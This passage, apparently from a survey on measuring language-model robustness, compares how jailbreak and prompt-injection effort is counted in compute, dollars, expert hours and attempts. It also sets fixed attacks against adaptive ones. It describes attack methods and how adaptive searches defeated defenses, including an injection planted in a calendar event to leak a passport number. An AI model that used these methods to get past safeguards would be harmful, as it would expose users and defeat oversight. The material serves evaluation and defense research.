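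A risk-compute curve plots the share of goals achieved so far against the average computation spent per goal. Suppose a tester runs the rewording attack on four goals and stops on each goal once the attack succeeds. The attack succeeds on the first goal at step 1, on the second at step 2, on the third at step 4, and never on the fourth.

| Steps allowed | Goals achieved | Average operations per goal |
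|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15 trillion |
| 2 | 50% | 26 trillion |
| 3 | 50% | 34 trillion |
| 4 | 75% | 41 trillion |

The compute to 50% risk is the average number of operations per goal when the attack has first succeeded on half of the goals, here 26 trillion. The average includes goals where the attack failed. By that point the attacker has used 105 trillion operations in total for two successes, or about 52 trillion per success.

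The other metric, average efficiency, is the area under the whole curve divided by the largest average computation. Here it is about 0.31. As printed, this formula gives an average risk without units, but the published results are in risk per trillion operations, so they are safer for ranking attacks than as absolute amounts. The metric is still useful for comparing attacks that never reach 50% risk. Neither the gradient-guided attack nor the rewording attack reached 50% against the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, so both have an infinite compute to 50% risk, but the rewording attack was seven times as efficient by this measure.

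The judge takes the same computation whatever the size of the target. If the target in the example had 1 billion parameters instead of 10 billion, its reply would take only 0.4 trillion operations, but a template attempt would fall only from 9 trillion to 5.4 trillion. The judge probably has a similar effect on the published results. By the formula, ten replies of typical length from the smallest Qwen2.5 model take at most about 3 trillion operations, but the template attack needed 8 trillion to reach 50% against it. Most of that must have gone to the judge. This would partly explain why the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much computation against a model 14 times the size. An attacker who reads the replies personally uses no computation for judging, but the reading takes time.

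The absolute totals don't quite fit the stated method. With the average lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, judging a single response would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the 9 trillion they give for breaking the base version of Tulu 3. This problem should affect comparisons between models that used the same pipeline less than it affects the totals.

### What the computation curves revealed

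The researchers ran the three classes of attack described above on ten models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The goals came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench (200 goals) and JailbreakBench (100). The researchers repeated each test with ten random seeds and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge success.

Tulu 3 is useful for this purpose because its developers released a version after every stage of training. The previous section gave the computation that the template attack needed at each stage. The success rates after ten steps on HarmBench show that the other attacks followed the same pattern:

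| Stage of Tulu 3 | Gradient-guided | Rewording | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most resistant after supervised fine-tuning, and the finished version was weaker against all three attacks. The pattern was nearly the same on JailbreakBench, which isn't a fully independent check because it shares some goals with HarmBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding correct answers made careful refusals less common, but they didn't test either explanation. The results cover only one training recipe, Tulu 3, so they don't show how often robustness drops after supervised fine-tuning.

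Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, are harder to rank. The safety training lowered the success rate of the rewording attack from 98% to 75%, and of the template attack from 86% to 83%. But the gradient-guided attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, and its average efficiency more than doubled. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient searches produce strings that no person would write.

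In their summary, Ehghaghi and colleagues write that safety training "increases aggregate cost while leaving some categories disproportionately accessible." This fits the two attacks that use ordinary language but not the gradient-guided attack, against which the safety-trained model did worse at every level of computation. The exception matters less if an attacker wants success on a typical goal, because templates take less computation against either model. The gradient-guided attack becomes attractive for goals on which templates keep failing, and only to someone who has the weights.

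Attack effort also differs widely between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. Under the template attack, reaching a 50% success rate against the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime, the attack was more efficient against the safety-trained model than against the original, so the averages would mislead a developer concerned mainly with cybercrime.

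The ten-step limit restricts what the curves can show. Ten template attempts against the supervised version of Tulu 3 used about 52 trillion operations, while ten gradient-guided steps against the next version used more than 500 trillion. An attacker with 500 trillion operations could have made roughly a hundred template attempts, but nobody measured how often those would succeed. Ten steps are also few for a gradient search. Howe and colleagues used up to 128.

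### Prices in dollars

Computation is hard to count for commercial models because developers rarely publish the models' sizes. Money is easier to count because prices per token are public. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful goals in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. This definition accounts for reuse, because an attacker can apply the same jailbreak to most goals in the field.

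Researchers at FAR.AI gathered 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. They did not change any candidate in response to the target's behavior. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about \$58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about \$278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one in this way would cost at least \$14,200.

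These averages divide the total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modeled someone who goes through the candidates in random order:

$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{candidates tried}\times\text{attempts per candidate}$$

The modeled attacker tries each candidate on 8 goals and drops it if it fails on more than half. Candidates that survive get a full test of 103 attempts, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The counted effort also rises when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because they amount to fewer separate weaknesses.

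The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on how it is counted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a simple average of \$24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. An attacker who screens candidates first would pay \$206, and one who runs the full test on every candidate would pay \$954, about 40 times the simple average. The order of the four models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

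The \$14,200 is a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack, used when no candidate works. The researchers assume that the expected number of successes in the pool could have been as high as three, the most that is compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. The bound is then roughly the cost of searching a third of the pool. Testing ten times as many candidates without success would raise it about tenfold, even if the model stayed the same. The published bound is the same for both strong models, and for biological attacks on both weak ones, because it depends more on how long the researchers searched than on how much the models differ.

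The prices also leave out expertise. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together 500 more candidates from the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% of the earlier candidates. Again, none worked against the two strong models. The dollar figures include neither the red-teamer's pay nor the work of building the toolkit, so FAR.AI describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

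### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures attack effort as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute found one for every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The UK government presented this increase as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

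One search against each of two systems is weak evidence for that conclusion. The ten minutes also went into finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours went into inventing a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore arises because the institute didn't have to count the research others had already done. If someone published a working attack on the newer system, the time would drop to minutes even though the system hadn't changed.

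The institute's other measurements vary widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that the latest models from different companies might take from 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. According to The Decoder, the institute's testers took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model), writes that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, some within hours.

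The seven hours in 2025 and the six hours in 2026 are for different kinds of requests, so comparing them doesn't show whether defenses improved. The 2025 figure is for biology, which companies have defended most heavily, and the institute usually found other kinds of requests much easier. Six hours for cyberattacks could be a real improvement, but confirming that would require earlier figures for cyberattacks.

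An attacker without the institute's access would probably also need more hours. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of those safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. This access is the practical equivalent of Kerckhoffs' principle, and it makes the institute's hours a cautious estimate, for the developer, of the time an outsider would need.

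*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a system of filters, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak that reliably drew out detailed answers to all of the target questions. Those hours are the combined effort of many searches, while the institute's 7 hours are the time to one success, so the ratio between them is meaningless. The study also recorded how often red-teamers found smaller weaknesses and how soon they found the first one, which are better measures for comparing systems.

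### Attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures attack effort by the number of attempts. In one test, an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. The attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Because a single attempt can be a whole conversation, ten attempts in this test may take far more work than ten template prompts.

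The company Gray Swan tested the same model with 1,810 prompt injections selected from its red-teaming arenas. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The count of 15 excludes the effort people spent writing the injections. In OpenAI's own injection tests, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but that is an average over single attacks, so it isn't comparable to Gray Swan's 15-attempt rate. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59%, but doesn't give an attack budget. These results show that the new model did better on the same tests, but not how much harder it has become to attack.

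### Whether the units fit on one axis

Money is the most promising common unit. At an assumed wage of \$200 an hour, the institute's 10 minutes would cost \$33, its 7 hours \$1,400, and the 1,700 hours of red-teaming \$340,000. These figures could be plotted on the same axis as FAR.AI's \$58 and \$14,200.

The resulting chart would be misleading because the tests differ in what counts as success, who attacks and what they attack. Timm and colleagues require success on 75% of a field's goals. The institute requires answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Gray Swan requires one success in 15. The institute's experts may have inside access, while FAR.AI assumes an attacker with a finished toolkit and no expertise. Some tests target a complete product with filters, and others target only the model. Converting attempts into operations would also require knowing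 the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the companies keep secret.

For now, only comparisons within one source are safe, such as the 8.5% against the 27.0%, and even those cover only the attack side. The institute believes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, and it found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2=0.097$). But none of these sources measures the developer's effort. A 40-fold rise in expert hours could have taken twice the defense effort or a thousand times as much, so it can't be turned into an offense-defense slope.

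### Whether raising the cost is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a developer should aim for "raising the adversarial cost floor high enough to deter realistic threat actors" rather than perfect robustness. Attackers have limited budgets, and a weakness that costs more to exploit than it is worth will rarely do harm. The UK AI Security Institute expects dangerous abilities to become cheap eventually, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay misuse and give governments and companies time to prepare. It calls this period an adaptation buffer.

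Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view and want evaluators to assume that an attacker will spend considerable resources on defeating the particular defense. One reason to agree is that a measured cost is only the cost of the best attack found so far, and it can drop suddenly when someone finds a better one. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, ran no attacks designed against a specific defense, and they expect that such attacks would make their models look weaker. Another reason is that one person may bear the cost of finding an attack while many others benefit from the published result. Attackers may also just switch to Grok 4.5 if it costs \$58 to break and Claude Fable 5 is expensive to break.

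A good cipher protects data only by making attacks take more effort. With a 128-bit key, trying keys at random would take more than $10^{38}$ attempts, and decades of public research have found no practical shortcut for the best ciphers, so people are right to call them secure. By contrast, a seven-hour jailbreak takes one expert a working day, and the next attack might take ten minutes. Making a model harder to attack also counts as robustness, but the developer has to say how much effort an attack takes, which attackers that would deter, and how hard anyone has looked for an easier attack.

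The stricter approach is also necessary to measure the cost at all. If the tester's budget runs out before an attack succeeds, two models whose attack costs differ a hundredfold can both be recorded as "more than \$14,200" or "infinite", and a developer whose latest training had doubled the attacker's cost could not tell.

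## Fixed and adaptive attacks

When an attack fails, a tester can record the failure or change the attack and try again. Most tests stop after recording the failure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy. Nasr and colleagues describe a common practice of testing new defenses with prompts that worked on earlier models.

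### Degrees of adaptation

Papers call an attack adaptive when it responds to the defense under test, but it can do so to different degrees:

- With reused prompts, the tester runs an existing list, and nothing changes when a prompt fails.
- A general search runs a published algorithm with its usual settings. The prompts change after each failure but the method doesn't, so the search may keep trying things that the defense happens to cover.
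- A targeted search makes use of the defense's design. For example, the tester might describe the defense to the model that writes the attacks, or feed the defense's verdicts back into the search.
- Experts who know the defense work out why it might fail and build an attack around that idea. If the attack fails, they look for another idea.

Knowing how a defense works and getting feedback from it are separate advantages for an attacker. *RATION* (2026) proposes a form of access control for AI agents and tests it with one fixed attack, written with knowledge of the defense, and two searches that can revise an attack over up to 200 runs per task. The fixed attack gets no feedback, whereas a general search gets feedback but doesn't use knowledge of the defense's design.

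Whether an attack adapts to the defense is also separate from how much effort goes into it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested eight defenses for Google's Gemini 2.0. The attacker plants text in a calendar event to make the model leak the user's passport number. For the non-adaptive tests, the researchers used three search methods to optimize injections against the undefended model, then tried those injections on the defended one. For the adaptive tests, they ran the same searches with the defense in place.

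One of the defenses, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text with special tokens and tells the model not to trust instructions inside it. In one kind of search, a model writes injections and a second model suggests improvements. Without adaptation, this search needed 31,720 queries to find its best injection, which succeeded 18% of the time against Spotlighting. Adaptation reduced the number of queries to 3,640 and raised the success rate to 82%. Testing only the search without adaptation would have made Spotlighting look fairly strong, even though that search used more queries.

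However, adapting an attack is not always the best way to improve it. A different search reached 75% against Spotlighting without adaptation, in 4,320 queries. In 8 of the 24 combinations of search and defense, the adaptive version did worse. The clearest case is a classifier that checks whether the model's response follows instructions in the retrieved text. Against it, the search with two models succeeded 68% of the time without adaptation and only 5% with adaptation, even though the adaptive version used twice as many queries. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give a search poor feedback while remaining just as vulnerable. The best adaptive result against this classifier was 15%, so a tester who ran only adaptive searches would have badly underestimated the risk.

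### Why a test gives a lower bound on risk

The case for adaptive testing starts from the premise that robustness means withstanding the strongest attacker within a budget. Average behavior is a poor guide to this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it.

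The other premise is that any test contains only some of the attacks that the budget would allow. Let $R_a(D)$ be the expected ASR of attack $a$ against a model with defense effort $D$, let $\mathcal{B}(A)$ be all the attacks that take effort $A$ or less, and let $T$ be the ones in the test. Then

$$R_T(D)=\max_{a\in T}R_a(D)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{B}(A)}R_a(D)=R^*(A,D)$$

The true risk $R^*$ is at least as high as the tested risk $R_T$, so the test gives a lower bound on risk. This assumes that the judge is right and ignores sampling error. Carlini and colleagues express the same bound as an upper bound on robustness.

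The trouble starts when a developer compares two such bounds. Write $G(D)=R^*(A,D)-R_T(D)$ for the risk that the test misses. When the developer trains the model further,

$$\Delta R_T=\Delta R^*-\Delta G$$

so the tested risk can fall because the true risk fell or because the test now misses more of it. Suppose that the tested ASR falls from 90% to 10% while the strongest attack within the budget goes from 95% to 93%. Both tests gave correct lower bounds, but nearly all of the 80-point improvement comes from the model learning to resist the attacks in the test.

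Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against earlier models. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%. But when Shi and colleagues ran a new search against Gemini 2.5, the ASR in the calendar scenario was still 94.6%, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.0, and the search needed half as many queries. The training helped more in other tests. The ASR of the same search fell from 99.8% to 53.6% when the attacker used email, and the ASR of a search that adds random tokens fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. The attack training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The fixed set was also for other tools, so the 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable. Still, Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only on the fixed set.

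A tester can tighten the bound by adding different attacks and counting a goal as achieved if any of them works. If two attacks each succeed on half of the goals, an attacker who uses both will succeed on between 50% and 100% of them, depending on how much the two halves overlap. Reporting only the higher of the two success rates would give 50% regardless of the overlap. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most effective attack separately for each example.

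A scaling curve measured on a fixed attack set can understate or overstate the gains from further training. Once the model has learned the set, the ASR stays near zero, which looks like a plateau even if further training is still making new attacks harder to find. The ASR can also keep falling as the model learns more of the set, even though new attacks have stopped getting harder to find. To tell whether robustness has saturated, the tester has to run the attack search again at each level of defense effort.

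### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had already run into this problem with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Each paper argued that its defense withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defenses depended on making the gradients useless, which blocked gradient-guided searches but didn't remove the images that fooled the classifier. Attacks that got around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the two exceptions was the best-known form of adversarial training. A model trained this way still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and the attacks did not contradict its developers'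 claims.

Carlini and colleagues collected the common mistakes into a checklist. Some of the checks rely on gradients or on limiting how much an image changes, but others carry over to language models:

- State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.
- Attack the whole defense, and don't test only with the attack used in training.
- Double the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the search hadn't finished.
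- Try attacks developed on a similar model. If they beat the direct attack, the direct attack probably isn't working properly.
- Try any new attack on a defense that others have already broken. If it fails there too, the attack may be at fault.

The comparison with attacks from a similar model would have exposed the problem with Gemini's classifier, against which injections from the undefended model did far better than the adaptive ones.

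The checklist came with a warning that a useless defense could pass every item, and later results soon supported this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then defeated all 13 of the recent defenses they examined, most of which had gone through such tests. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

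### The gap in tests of language models

Most of the published language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested followed the same pattern.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses against prompt injection. Each defense protected an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers ran five fixed attacks and six adaptive searches that revised an injection based on the agent's behavior. The highest attack success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

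| Defense | How it works | Highest ASR, fixed | Highest ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around untrusted text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | Filters retrieved text | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Filters retrieved text | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test | 33.6% | 50.0% |
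| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with a hidden second run | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The 20-point rise overstates the effect of adapting to a defense. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. With no defense to adapt to (first row), the highest ASR still rose by 11 points, so easier targets and stronger searches may explain around half of the average gap. By the same reasoning, they may explain 4.5 points of the 11.5-point average gap on Llama-3.1-8B.

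Comparisons between defenses are safer because every defense faced the same 40 cases in the adaptive test. PIGuard looked much better than Sandwiching against fixed attacks, but the best adaptive attack on PIGuard succeeded in 20 cases, compared with 11 for the best one on Sandwiching. A developer who chose by the fixed results would have picked the weaker defense. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two ways of training GPT-OSS-20B. The method that did better on fixed tests had an attack success rate of 57.4% under adaptive attack, compared with 37.0% for the other.

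The size of the gap depends on the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user. For each of two kinds of agent, the benchmark has 180 pages, one for each combination of ten websites, six innocent-looking pop-ups and three harmful outcomes. Browser-use agents see a screenshot and a list of the page's elements, while computer-use agents see only the screenshot. An attack succeeds if the agent requests a malicious file, types into a fake sign-in page or grants a permission before the defense intervenes.

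The adaptive attacker knew how the defense worked but had no access to its weights. A language model used the defense's feedback to rewrite the pop-up and adjust the page's appearance for up to ten rounds. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times so that one chance success wouldn't decide the result. The adaptive attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time on average across 11 defenses for browser-use agents, and 91.87% across 10 defenses for computer-use agents.

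Those averages are less informative about adaptation than they seem, because most of the defenses had already failed against the fixed pages. The corresponding averages for the fixed pages are about 81% and 78%. Most of the difference comes from the few defenses that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, attack success rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for browser-use agents and from 24.3% to 78.3% for computer-use agents. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages came from an image-complexity check that plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger, and a fixed test could not have revealed that the defense depended on those borders.

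A defense's results can also differ between fixed sets. On older pages whose pop-ups openly state the harmful task, several of the same defenses held the ASR close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a defense on their own fixed pages. After they fine-tuned WARD, a detector that reads the page and the screenshot, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 87.0% to zero for browser-use agents. But false alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%, so the detector seems to have learned to recognize the pop-ups more than the harm. Training on a narrow set can sometimes generalize better. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that training a detector on simple paraphrases of attacks also made it more robust to much stronger adaptive attacks that were not in its training data. Results on the fixed attacks alone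 would not have distinguished these two outcomes.

### Objections to adaptive testing

The lower-bound argument holds at any attack budget, so it doesn't depend on the unlimited resources that critics can object no real attacker has. Carlini and colleagues do ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, and Nasr and colleagues also assume ample resources, but many adaptive attacks need few. Zhang and colleagues needed at most ten rounds per page, and Shi and colleagues spent less than \$10 on a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

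An attacker may not need to query the target. When Zhang and colleagues took successful pages developed against one agent and tried them on two others, the average success rates were between 84% and 95%.

The objection does apply to studies that report only the success rate of an attacker with ample resources, because that figure doesn't show differences in the resources that attacks need. Testers should therefore run adaptive attacks at several resource levels and report the success rate at each.

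A second worry is that results aren't comparable when every defense faces a different attack. Nasr and colleagues raise this about their own results, which come from different benchmarks and attacks. The usual remedy is to use the same attack procedure against every defense, rather than the same prompts. *APEX* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, runs the same procedures separately against each defense, on the same cases. One procedure allows up to four rounds of revision. The prompts differ across defenses, but the search rules and budget stay the same. *RATION* instead develops its attacks against its own defense and replays them on the others. This is a harder test for *RATION* than for its competitors, so the results can't be used to rank them fairly.

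Even a shared attack procedure may suit some defenses better than others. Gemini's classifier would have ranked well if the only attack had been the search that it disrupted. Running several procedures and keeping the most successful attack on each defense reduces this problem, but a different procedure might still change the ranking.

The third objection, that the result depends on the tester's skill, is correct. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raised it about the 2019 checklist, which relies on human experience. Tramèr and colleagues went further and argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI agents. One agent broke 75% of the image defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. The agents date from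 March 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

A successful attack shows a real weakness no matter who found it, but a failed attack may mean either that the defense is strong or that the tester missed something. Fixed tests have the same problem, since they depend on the skill of whoever wrote the prompts, often for a different model. If the tester improves the search while measuring a scaling curve, the stronger attacks on later checkpoints would make robustness seem to level off, so the tester should also run the final version of the search on the earlier checkpoints.

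### What fixed sets are good for

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and gives every version of a model the same inputs. It also represents attackers who copy prompts from a forum and give up if they don't work. A defense that fails a fixed test doesn't need an adaptive one, so a fixed test would have been enough to rule out most of the defenses that Zhang and colleagues tried.

A low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports about 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, against each of two Anthropic models. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive search, which revised its prompts based on the models' replies, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of goals,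 respectively. The search used more queries per goal, so not all of the difference comes from adaptation. But the fixed disguises already succeed so rarely that testing with them could hardly detect further improvement in either model.

Fixed attacks could still detect a model getting worse. In the same study, another attack, which rewords each request persuasively once without seeing any replies, succeeded on 0.42% of goals against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. This looks like a regression, but Franco had also switched to a different model for writing the prompts, which might explain part of the increase. Running the saved Fable 5 prompts on Fable 5.1 would help separate the two explanations, and only a fixed set allows that check.

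## Success rates at their ceiling and floor

Attacks that almost always succeed are poor at detecting improvement, as are attacks that almost never succeed, such as Franco's fixed disguises. A tester can move the success rate against the same model from one end of the scale to the other just by changing the number of attempts.

### Best-of-K success

Suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the best-of-K success rate is

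$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose a developer trains a model in three steps, each of which divides $p$ by ten, and tests it with 500 attempts per goal.

| Success rate per attempt ($p$) | Best-of-500 ASR | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 7 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 6,932 |

The attacker needs ten times as many attempts in the second row as in the first, but someone who saw only the success rates in these two rows would think that the defense had stopped working. With 200 goals, the tester would expect the attack to fail on about one goal in the second row and none in the first, a difference that could easily be chance. The next step is no more effective than the one before, but it would look like a breakthrough because the success rate finally drops noticeably.

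For small $p$, $\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx 1-e^{-Kp}$, so the result depends almost entirely on the product $Kp$. The ASR stays between 5% and 95% only when $Kp$ is between about 0.05 and 3. A test with 500 attempts can therefore measure values of $p$ from about 0.01% to 0.6%, and outside that range the ASR looks flat.

### What zero successes can rule out

If 200 independent attempts all fail, the measured ASR is 0%, but the result only rules out success rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, because a model with $p=1.5\%$ would still produce 200 failures in a row about 5% of the time. In general, $n$ failures and no successes give an upper limit of about $3/n$. FAR.AI's lower bound of \$14,200 on the cost of a jailbreak uses the same calculation. Showing that $p$ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

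A limit of 1.5% is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 attempts on a goal would almost certainly succeed, so the same model could score 0% in a one-shot test and 100% in a best-of-1,000 test.

If the 200 attempts were on 200 different goals, the limit applies only to the average success rate across those goals. If the model complies half the time with two of the goals and never with the rest, a test with one attempt per goal would miss both weaknesses a quarter of the time.

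### Why some goals hold out for so long

The formula for best-of-K success holds for one goal at a time. Across a whole test, $p$ varies, and the average behaves very differently. A common way to describe the variation is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of goals still unachieved after $K$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^K\big]=\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,\mathrm{d}p=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

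where $B$ is the constant that makes the distribution add up to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a single goal, the chance of holding out shrinks exponentially with $K$. For the average, it shrinks only as a power of $K$.

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1.5$, the average $p$ is 25%. About 11% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts on each, and about 5.6% after 400. If every goal had a $p$ of exactly 25%, less than one in a trillion would remain unbroken after 100 attempts. More remain when $p$ varies because the easy goals tend to be broken first, leaving the hard ones. A goal that has withstood 100 attempts has an expected $p$ of only 0.5%, one fiftieth of the original average.

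This variation also makes the ceiling less abrupt. If training cuts every $p$ in this example tenfold, the best-of-500 ASR falls from 95% to 84%, and a second tenfold cut brings it to about 52%. The first cut now produces a visible drop in ASR, though a much smaller one than the second.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tests this explanation on data from two earlier studies. In one, small Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. In the other, attackers repeatedly tried random variations of 159 harmful requests on models from the Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama families. For each problem or request, the chance that all $K$ attempts failed fell exponentially with $K$, while the average usually fell as a power of $K$. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose ASR rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded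 against it within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. The paper also proves that a power law with exponent $b$ requires the density of $p$ to behave like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, which means that the hardest goals set the exponent.

### Forecasting high attempt counts from low ones

A tester who knows the distribution of $p$ can estimate the ASR at 1,000 attempts without making them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Beta distribution to 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests. It tested three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two judges. The forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as exact, was off by 12 points. That method underestimates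 the risk because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

Their results also show that one budget isn't enough to rank attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to spelling did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial strings. By 15 attempts it had overtaken the trained model, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75%. (Feng and colleagues describe a small $\alpha$ as a sign that risk grows quickly with more attempts. Their formula implies the opposite, since a small $\alpha$ means that unachieved goals run out slowly.)

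In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, $p$ is roughly log-normal across goals, which leaves fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent grows with the number of attempts. Biroli tested this with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests against two small Qwen2.5 models, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. When Biroli fitted both distributions to the first 100 attempts, the log-normal predicted the share of surviving requests to within a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta to within a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

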